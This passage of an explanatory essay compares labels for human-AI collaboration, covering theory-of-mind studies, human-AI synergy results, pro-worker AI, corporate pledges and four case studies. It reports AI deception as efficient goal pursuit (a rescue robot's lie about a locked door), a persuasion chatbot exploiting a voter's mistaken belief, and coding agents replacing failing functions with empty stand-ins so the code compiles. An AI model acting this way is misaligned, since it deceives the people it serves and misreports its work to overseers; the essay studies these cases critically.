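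The team then built 390 test cases in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief. In one, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. A weaker model accepted the plan and suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch, while GPT-5 corrected the mistake. The table shows the average score for the proposed solution across the test's four fields: software, personal preferences, culture and education. In the first column, the model just helps the user. In the second, the prompt also tells it to infer and use the user's beliefs and background. The third adds ten turns of earlier conversation.

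| Model | Simply asked to help | Told to infer beliefs first | With ten earlier turns as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 42 | 48 | 62 |

The models could therefore infer more about their users than they used by default. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to reason step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs, raised its average only to 26. When Ruan and colleagues gave models the beliefs and background of a different user, the solutions got worse on average. This suggests the content of the user model matters, not just the extra thinking.

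The improvement with longer conversations is harder to interpret, because those conversations can contain clues about the task as well as the user. The test also has two weaknesses. A language model wrote most of the scenarios and another marked the answers, although human experts mostly agreed with the marking. Every user in the test is also mistaken about something, so the test can't measure how often a model would correct a user who was right.

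In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results for two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested four methods that raise scores on the story tests, two based on prompts and two on further training. None produced a significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, programming or editing. In simulated counselling, the best methods raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.37 to 7.58, but the two training methods made Llama's answers worse on ethics.

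They also asked 100 people to rank the different versions' replies in conversations about personal problems, such as academic pressure. People slightly preferred the prompted versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both models are now old, so the study is little guide to what current ones can do. But it shows that a better score on story tests is a poor predictor of whether users will notice any benefit.

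*RealCompanion* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which models read a conversation and inferred the speakers' beliefs, desires, emotions and trust. The models then had to use only those inferences to predict how the conversation would continue. They could identify the mental states but could not use them to make the prediction. *RealCompanion* follows the same people's conversations with AI companions over months, so researchers can check a claim about someone's state on day 40 against what that person said on day 9.

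Researchers have also begun to train models for this ability directly. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) uses the name "human-aware language models" for models that learn from conversations with simulated users whose mental states the researchers specify. They test personalisation separately from the ability to track what someone else knows. Remembering that a user is vegetarian, for example, is a different skill from noticing that she wrongly thinks a dish contains no meat.

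Ruan and colleagues trained a small model on cases like those in their test, and its solutions improved in all four fields. Current language models therefore seem to have part of the ability that Kambhampati described, but they don't use it reliably unless prompted or trained to.

### White lies

A machine that knows what someone believes can also work out which false statements that person would accept. Kambhampati writes in his slides, "Lying is possible only because we can model others' mental states!" His example is a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to get the owner to eat healthily.

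A small change to model reconciliation would allow a machine to lie. The original theoretical paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), requires every correction to agree with the machine's own model. Without that rule, the machine can give explanations that are false according to its own model. The invented costs from the blocked corridor show why it might do so. If several passages have collapsed, a truthful explanation might have a cost of 8, and a simple lie about one locked door a cost of 2. The total for the detour would then be 22 with the truthful explanation, 20 with no explanation and 16 with the lie. The calculation that earlier favoured explaining now favours lying, even though the robot's goal is still to find the injured people.

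*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) argues that manipulation is more than a problem of misaligned values. Even if the robot shares the commander's goal and understands it perfectly, deceiving her may be the most efficient way to reach it. A machine that had learned her preferences in an assistance game would avoid deceiving her only if it had also learned how much she objects to lies.

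They asked 147 people online about several such cases in an imaginary rescue. In one, a searcher says an area is clear when it isn't, so that a teammate will search elsewhere. In another, the searcher blames a single blocked door instead of listing all the debris. In a third, the searcher blocks a teammate's path to force them to open a locked door. Some participants imagined misleading a human teammate, others judged a robot that did so, and a third group imagined misleading a robot.

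Many people were clearly for or against deception, with fewer in between. It made little difference whether a human or a robot misled the human teammate. People were more willing to mislead a robot, and about 60 per cent of those with a robot teammate accepted the lie about the door. Support for that lie fell when participants learned that a human teammate would find out.

These answers do not justify deception by real robots. The questions told participants that the lie would improve the team's performance or make the explanation more effective, which a real robot could not guarantee. No participant played the person being deceived, whose consent seems more relevant than a bystander's approval.

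Requiring every statement to be true would rule out the lie about the door, but the machine would still choose which facts to report. Model reconciliation leaves facts out by design, because a commander with too much information may miss what matters. The omitted facts could include a danger that would make her cancel the plan. A designer could require the machine to report certain risks whether or not they affect its explanation, but someone would have to decide which risks to include.

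Kambhampati adds that his group's methods can also produce behaviour that is deliberately hard to interpret, which could be useful against an opponent. He presents human-aware AI as a way to build better partners, but the label applies to any system that can model people, whatever its purpose. It would cover a program that worked out which pensioners misunderstood their bank's security rules and used those misunderstandings to empty their accounts.

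## Labels for dividing work between people and AI

Several other labels describe how a person and an AI system divide a job. Companies often use them loosely, but they imply different things about who starts an action, who can stop it and who is accountable for the result.

### Five arrangements

Suppose an online shop uses AI to handle refund requests. With a human in the loop, the program recommends a refund and a clerk approves it before the shop pays. With a human on the loop, the program pays refunds itself while the clerk watches and can step in. The main difference is that a busy clerk delays refunds in the first arrangement but not in the second.

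*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, distinguishes weapons with a human in the loop, which attack only on a person's command, from weapons with a human on the loop, which select and attack targets unless a person overrides them. The EU's expert group later used both terms for forms of oversight, and added "human in command" for the power to decide whether to use a system at all. In machine learning, "human in the loop" can also refer to people who label training examples, and they usually have no say in what the finished system does.

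Human-AI teaming means treating a person and an AI system as members of one team with a shared task. In the shop, the program might pass an odd request to the clerk with a question, and the clerk might hand back a batch of easy ones. In a 2022 report on teaming, the US National Academies say that people should be in charge of these teams, for both ethical and practical reasons.

Augmented intelligence is a newer name for something close to Engelbart's idea. Under this approach, the clerk decides each case and asks the program for the customer's history when it would help. The American Medical Association has preferred "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" since 2018, to emphasise that the software assists doctors.

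Hybrid intelligence has the most ambitious goal of the five labels. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Zeynep Akata and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and reaches goals that neither could reach alone. The shop would qualify if the clerk and the program together uncovered a fraud that each would have missed separately, but faster refunds would not be enough.

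| Label | Who starts an action | Who can stop it | Who usually answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The program proposes it and the person approves it | The person, by withholding approval | The person who approved it, and the employer |
| Human on the loop | The program | The person, if she notices in time | The employer, though the blame often falls on the person watching |
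| Human-AI teaming | Either | Depends on the design, but most proponents give the person the final say | The people on the team and their employer |
| Augmented intelligence | The person | The person, by ignoring the advice | The person and the employer |
| Hybrid intelligence | Either | Left open | Left open, although responsibility is one of the agenda's four research themes |

The last column depends on the law more than on the label. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him.

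The person on the loop sometimes takes the blame when the system fails. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. The driver did neglect her job, but Uber had designed that job, which was to watch a car that rarely needed her to intervene.

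### Can software be a teammate?

Supporters of teaming have in mind work that nobody can fully plan in advance, such as a rescue. If an assistant only responds to requests, the person has to think of every request. Gary Klein and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, argued that team members must be able to predict and direct one another and maintain a shared understanding of the task. Because the situation changes, they have to keep adjusting to one another.

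In a 2018 experiment, Nathan McNeese and colleagues tested a program as the pilot in three-member crews that flew a simulated drone. These crews did about as well overall as crews with an inexperienced human pilot, but they processed targets less efficiently. The program was also poor at anticipating what information the others would need. Supporters conclude that mutual adaptation is the missing ability, but the results are also evidence that software without it can be a disappointing teammate.

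Shneiderman rejects the comparison with a teammate, first because it helps the people who built or bought a program avoid blame. A program cannot explain a decision, apologise for it or lose its job over it in the way a human colleague can. He prefers the wording of a surgical robot's manufacturer, which told patients that the surgeon performs the operation using the robot.

He also thinks the metaphor leads to worse designs. Designers who picture a colleague tend to copy what colleagues do, such as talking and taking turns. They may neglect what computers do better than any colleague, such as searching a huge database or displaying hundreds of items at once. In the refund example, a screen that sorts 300 requests by risk would probably help the clerk more than a voice assistant that discusses them one at a time.

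The Air Canada case suggests that the metaphor need not mislead courts, but most mistakes never reach a court, so Shneiderman's point about responsibility still matters inside organisations. His point about design is less decisive, because Klein's requirements that a teammate be predictable and open to direction are close to his own interface rules, and software can meet them without a name or a voice. The two sides still disagree about how much initiative software should take.

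*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 500 people developed ideas with a language model. The model either rewrote their ideas or offered suggestions and questions for them to use. Both methods improved the ideas. Rewriting improved them substantially, but it also made them more alike and left people feeling less ownership of them. Offering suggestions and questions avoided these drawbacks. A company might reasonably choose rewriting if it needs one good slogan, and suggestions and questions if it wants a wide range of proposals.

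Supporters of teaming can also cite *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals who used AI produced product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. But the AI was a chat program that answered prompts, which Shneiderman could fairly call a tool. The study shows that software can supply some of what a colleague contributes, but it didn't test whether software works better when its designers treat it as a colleague, because everyone with AI used the same kind of program. A manager might also conclude from the result that one employee with AI can replace two without it.

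### Do combinations beat their parts?

Researchers judge a person working with AI by two standards. "Human augmentation" means that the combination does better than the person alone. "Synergy" means that it also does better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates why the choice of standard matters with two tasks from the same study, in which people saw the answer of a program that was right 73 per cent of the time.

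| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people did much better with the program than without it, but they would have done even better by accepting all its answers. For every 100 reviews, they must have changed at least four of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any of its mistakes. On the birds, they corrected at least 17 of the program's 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the program.

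Their 2024 paper is a meta-analysis that pools 370 separate results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks scored in different ways, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary, with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone on this measure, a medium to large effect. They scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the AI, which is a small but statistically significant difference.

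About 85 per cent of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and combinations lost by 0.27 on these. On creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, they gained 0.19. That gain was based on only 34 results and was not statistically different from zero, although it was significantly better than the loss on decisions. The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered more than the type of task. Combinations gained 0.46 where the person was better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better.

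In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Most advocates of augmentation recommend this arrangement, and in many settings employers or the law require it. The results suggest that it works well when the person is better at the task than the AI, but otherwise wastes some of the AI's ability.

These experiments mostly tested older systems that classified or predicted things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents for most of the searching, reading and extraction. Their October 2026 version contains 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

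| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Generative AI has therefore not removed the problem. The larger loss is only weak evidence that the problem has got worse, because the margins of error overlap. When Vaccaro and colleagues excluded eight unusual experiments, the loss fell to 0.20 but remained significant.

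A trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) shows how such a loss can arise in medicine. Fifty doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily have been chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, which suggests that the doctors with access did not know how to use it well.

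*AutoAnalysis* also found that combinations did better on both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to settle the matter. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over the person alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant difference. These findings are tentative because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

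Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the result on synergy also rests on fewer studies than the total suggests, and most of the research on generative AI cannot show whether the person added anything. The "better of the two" standard puts combinations at a slight disadvantage, because the higher score may partly reflect luck. Gains over people alone, however, may be overstated. Small experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

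The automation could introduce errors. A second AI agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of decisions in a sample from the first screening and 83 per cent in a sample of full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The human checks were equally small, and the researchers did them themselves.

Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the experiments probably used models much less capable than those now on sale. Newer models might give better explanations or detect when a person is about to make a mistake. But they are also better than people at more tasks, and the 2024 analysis found losses on tasks where the AI was better. Stronger models could therefore make synergy rarer unless people change how they divide the work.

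These results are discouraging for hybrid intelligence but not conclusive, because the 2024 analysis left out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do without the other. It required a score for each working alone. Akata and colleagues' definition emphasises the tasks that were left out. The results are less of a problem for a human in the loop, whose purpose may be to make someone accountable or to protect a customer's rights. An employer can accept a somewhat lower score for those reasons, but should not then claim that the person is there to improve accuracy.

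### The Turing Trap and pro-worker AI

None of these experiments covered the effects on the person's job or pay. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that imitating human abilities makes machines better substitutes for workers. Workers who are easy to replace lose the bargaining power to demand a share of the gains. The people who control the technology then have little reason to change course, which is why he calls it a trap. Workers whom machines augment are still needed and keep some bargaining power.

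Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is a limited ambition. If an ancient Greek inventor had automated all the work of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery but no vaccines. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes him as saying that automation and augmentation can both be profitable, but that technologists, managers and entrepreneurs overemphasise automation. He wants the balance to shift towards augmentation and does not propose banning any kind of system. An outsider could study whether investment is shifting that way, but could not test an individual product for the Turing Trap.

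Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, propose a more exact standard, calling a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise is well paid only if it is both needed and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and guards about $40,000, mainly because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

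The paper divides technologies into five types according to their effect on expertise:

| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Automation | A robot installs the cables | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A device lets less-trained staff measure blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
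| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need specialist installers | Rises |

Only the last type is unambiguously pro-worker. A better tool can reduce a worker's income because higher output may lower the price of the work. If an electrician installs 20 per cent more cable but the price per metre falls by 30 per cent, her revenue falls by 16 per cent.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the differences with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One gives such detailed instructions that an airline can hire people with no training. Another helps qualified mechanics diagnose difficult faults and learn faster, though it also lets beginners compete with experienced staff. The third, the only one that clearly meets the definition, trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut.

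The first tool would probably do very well in the kind of experiment Vaccaro and colleagues collect, because an untrained person would maintain an aircraft far better with it than without it. That counts as a large gain in human augmentation, but the tool would also destroy the value of the mechanics' training. A company can therefore show that its product augments people even if the product leaves most of them worse off.

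Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at collaboration than at automation in many jobs. They argue that an automatic system has to be right nearly all the time, whereas even an imperfect stethoscope helps a doctor make better diagnoses. But a stethoscope can't diagnose anyone by itself, and where an AI system can do the whole task, the employer will also compare a person using the system with the system alone. The 2026 results suggest that the person and system together often do worse. The argument is stronger for work such as remodelling a kitchen, where the system can advise but someone still has to fit the cupboards.

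The paper's real examples are harder to classify than its imaginary ones. An assistant from Schneider Electric reportedly halves the time engineers need for maintenance reports, but there are no data on wages. An AI search tool for US patent examiners is pro-worker if it lets them make deeper comparisons, but may only save labour if it just speeds up what they already did. In China, couriers with hearing impairments performed better than other couriers after they got a voice chatbot that lets them communicate with customers by text. Acemoglu and colleagues call this chatbot pro-worker, although the other couriers now face stronger competition, which is the reason Acemoglu and colleagues gave for calling expertise-levelling tools ambiguous.

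They also compare an assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks with the app that Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and say that the difference is "intention". An auditor who examined only the software might be unable to tell which was pro-worker. The economist Joshua Gans complains that he is not sure anyone knows what pro-worker AI is, even after reading a paper meant to define it. That seems too harsh on the definition, which is clear enough, but it seems fair to doubt whether anyone can apply it to a product that has not yet been used.

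Acemoglu and colleagues accept that automation has benefits, and they do not promise to forgo any technology. Their proposals are for governments and include changing the tax code, which they think favours investment in machines over workers, and protecting workers' expertise from companies that would copy it without payment. Economists could check the results by looking at wages and employment, but usually only years after an employer had bought the software.

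### Humanist and human-centric companies

Microsoft adopted the phrase "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, when it formed a team to build AI that far exceeds human performance. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, describes systems that always work in the service of people and tend to specialise in one field. He says the company will not build an unlimited system with a high degree of autonomy. He wants AI to be subordinate and controllable, and to support human jobs rather than take them away. In a shorter statement, he promises AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it".

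Suleyman's examples make these limits less clear. Medical diagnosis is a specialised field, but he also plans a general-purpose companion for everyone that helps with learning, work and emotional support. He reports that a Microsoft system solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult published medical cases, while doctors solved about 20 per cent. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference materials. Suleyman presents the system as extra support for doctors, but the test compared it with them, so it isn't evidence that the two work well together.

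Suleyman says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system that keeps improving itself. He asks who should judge whether developers are serving humanity, and he welcomes accountability and oversight. But his statement does not set a maximum level of autonomy or name an outside body that could inspect the systems and stop a project. If Microsoft released a highly autonomous product, an outsider could not show that it had broken a specific promise.

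The company also had commercial reasons to start the team. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and limited the size of the models it could train. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the launch as an attempt to catch up in the race to build such a system, although Suleyman rejects the idea of a race. Microsoft could sincerely want both to make AI safer and to catch up, but competition would make any limit on autonomy harder to keep.

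The start-up Humans& put the idea in its name and plans to build "human-centric" tools that help people communicate and collaborate, according to CNA's *AI startup Humans& raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation*, a Reuters story from January 2026. Its founders include researchers from Anthropic, Google and xAI. One of them, Andi Peng, told the New York Times that she had left Anthropic partly because it was training its model to work alone for hours, while she thought of people and machines as complementary. Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority* quotes the interview, with obvious scepticism about the founders' former employers.

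Humans& has chosen to build something other than an agent that works alone all day, and customers will be able to see whether it does. Its stated aim of empowering workers instead of replacing them is harder to check. Software that helps five people coordinate well enough to do the work of six empowers all five, but may leave a sixth person without a job. The customer decides whether that happens, and the founders have not publicly committed to refusing customers who use the software to employ fewer people.

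### The Pro-Human Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is much more specific about what nobody should build. Its signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and more than 300 organisations. The Future of Life Institute's copy is dated New Orleans, 26 to 28 January. The press release that accompanied the declaration's publication in March, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), presents the principles as a definition of the "pro-human" movement's goals.

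The declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It also opposes systems that can copy themselves, resist shutdown, control weapons of mass destruction or improve themselves autonomously. This could rule out part of what the leading laboratories plan. The declaration also says that chatbots should be tested before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and should not pretend to be human.

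Outsiders could check several of these demands, such as whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine or whether an operator can shut a system down promptly, at least under test conditions. "Broad scientific consensus" is much vaguer, and the declaration does not say who would decide that scientists had reached it. It also calls for independent reviewers with the power to prohibit a highly autonomous system before anyone develops it, which goes well beyond Microsoft's general statement welcoming oversight. However, these are demands for new laws, and signing the declaration does not give anyone access to a company's systems.

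Suleyman signed the declaration, although he leads a team with "superintelligence" in its name. The declaration does not define the word, so he could argue that it excludes specialised systems. The ban would then be narrower than many supporters may assume, since it would not cover even a medical system that outperforms every doctor. If such a system does count, Microsoft would need scientific agreement and public support before continuing.

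The preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* condemns a "race to replace" people in most jobs, but none of its principles forbids employers from replacing workers. They include shared prosperity and democratic support for major changes to work. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, seems to address this gap in a supplement to the declaration. It supports the principles but adds that work is essential to human dignity and that AI should not displace workers. It also asks for stronger collective bargaining and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. A union with those powers could negotiate over a particular system before an employer introduced it, and later check how many of its members had kept their jobs.

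## Four systems judged by each label

A planetary rover, a persuasive chatbot, a fleet of coding agents and an automated benefits decision involve people in very different ways, so they are a useful test of the labels. "Human in the loop" here means that a person approves the system's actions in advance, since the looser meaning would include every chatbot that someone types to.

### A rover on Mars

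NASA's Perseverance rover has explored a crater on Mars since 2021. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to get there, so engineers can't steer the rover in real time. They send it a plan, and it finds its own way around the rocks.

The rover is not human-aware, and it has little need to be, because there is nobody nearby whose beliefs it could usefully model. The engineers on Earth have to be "AI-aware", in Kambhampati's phrase, but that seems reasonable for a small team of specialists.

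It is also not human-compatible, because it carries out commands without treating them as clues to what people want. It is still safe, because its abilities are limited and there is nobody for it to hurt. It also meets the human-centric standard easily, because it makes no decisions about anyone's rights.

Whether the rover is human-centred depends on the definition. It can score high on both axes of Shneiderman's chart, since it drives itself and people decide where it goes. This means a human is in the loop for the planning but not the steering. Serafini and colleagues would probably exclude the rover, like their satellite, because it affects nobody nearby. It also breaks their rule on intervention, because a stop command could arrive 20 minutes late.

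### A chatbot that changes minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and rated it again. Half the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

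In most groups of human persuaders, the best performer could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
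| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could have been chance, and remained 4.1 points behind the AI. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly as a debater and cut its replies from about 294 words to 55.

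Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they restricted it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the partner had lied, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

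In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation probably has little lasting effect, but a campaign could hold many conversations.

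The experiments don't show that the AI understood people very well. Writing quickly and at length may have been enough to produce the results. Other evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, with earlier work by Hackenburg's team, in which personalisation had only small effects.

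A chatbot that did model people well could still act against their interests. Suppose a campaign against a new property tax uses one, and it infers that a pensioner wrongly thinks the tax will apply to her flat. The chatbot could use this to correct her or to exploit her mistake, and if its only aim were to win her vote, it would have reason to exploit the mistake. It would be human-aware if the label describes the ability to model people, but not if Kambhampati's talk of collaboration is part of the definition.

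This chatbot is not human-centred with respect to the pensioner, because its designers built it around the campaign's needs. The campaign, however, is the user, and it directs a tool that does the work of many canvassers. The chatbot would therefore be human-centred under a definition that considers only users.

It isn't human-compatible either. Its objective is to change her vote, so it treats her objections as obstacles rather than as evidence about what it should do. Redesigning it as an assistance game wouldn't necessarily help her, because the person in the game could be the campaign manager. The machine would then learn the manager's preferences and keep working against the voter's.

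The version in the experiments would also fail the human-centric test if a campaign used it in the EU, because people didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. An ethics committee had approved this for research. The AI Act requires disclosure, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. The Act bans manipulation only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. So a labelled chatbot that made only true claims might be legal, though people could still disagree about whether it respected a voter's dignity.

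There was no human in the loop, since the AI replied in less than a second. A campaign could have a worker approve every message, but that would slow the chatbot and might reduce its advantage. The experiment both slowed and shortened the replies, so it can't show how much of the advantage depended on speed.

### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a large toolkit for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes had caused leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model he used, so he has an interest in the result.

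The job took 11 days, with up to about 64 agents working at once. Typically one agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it.

The agents added more than a million lines. Sumner could not have checked them all, because even reading day and night for 11 days would have given him less than a second for each. He spent about three hours with the model working out rules for the translation, tried them on three files, and then monitored the agents. When something went wrong, he usually changed their instructions instead of repairing the code himself.

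He had to do this several times. Early on, some agents used commands that interfered with other agents' unfinished work, so he banned those commands. Later he asked them to make every part of the program compile, and they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

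Before accepting the new version, Sumner read much of its code alongside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. He also confirmed that Bun's existing tests were actually running. More than 60,000 ran on one version of Linux alone, and all of them passed. The Bun post still lists 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did, all of which Sumner's team has since fixed. In one case, a line that ran in every Zig version was missing from the finished Rust version, although the developer version still worked.

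Anthropic has used the translation in its own coding product, Claude Code, since June. Willison (2026) found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been officially released in his own copy. This supports the claim that the program is in wide use, but it is little evidence of how many errors remain.

Sumner had control over the whole project. He could stop the agents, change their instructions, refuse the result or keep the old program. He had much less control over individual lines, and relied on tests and other agents to check most of them. This worked partly because the old program showed what the new one should do. An engineer with 64 agents building an entirely new product would have no such reference, and the tests might contain the same misunderstandings as the code.

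Evidence from a whole company also suggests that people check less when agents write more. In June 2025 a software company set out to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews) its engineers completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer roughly doubled. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times compared with early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

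Humans reviewed 68 per cent of requests, down from 89 per cent, and commented on about 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this measure misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had many reviewers, so its experience is only an indirect guide to one person supervising dozens of agents.

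*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similar findings that many pull requests written by AI receive no review, and that people who do get involved often steer the agent instead of checking its code independently. Sumner also steered a good deal, although he read some of the code too.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance as "over the loop", and warns that individual harms are detected late under this arrangement. That term better describes Sumner's role during most of the work, though he was in the loop when he decided whether to accept the finished program.

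The project was human-centred by Shneiderman's standard if that standard is about control over the result, because the agents saved their work in steps that an engineer could undo, and Sumner could see what they were doing. It would fail a standard that required a person to understand each change, so this verdict is disputed too. It was human-centric only in the weak sense that a programming toolkit makes no decisions about people's rights.

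The empty stand-ins are the best evidence on whether the agents were human-aware or human-compatible. The agents followed the words of Sumner's instruction and missed what he obviously meant, so they were at most partly human-aware. They were not human-compatible either, because a machine built on Russell's principles would have treated "get it to compile" as evidence of a larger aim, a program that works, and might have asked before removing anything. However, the agents did accept correction, so people can sometimes correct a system that lacks Russell's design.

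### A benefits decision with a signature

Suppose software calculates that someone is no longer entitled to housing support, and an official has to sign the decision before the letter goes out. That puts a human in the loop, but whether it protects the claimant depends on how well the official can recognise a mistake.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before using an algorithm.

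A reviewer can even increase the number of errors. Suppose the software gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong. If the reviewer corrects 20 of these errors but also overturns 45 correct decisions, 125 people get the wrong result. An agency that counted only the 20 corrections would think the safeguard was working.

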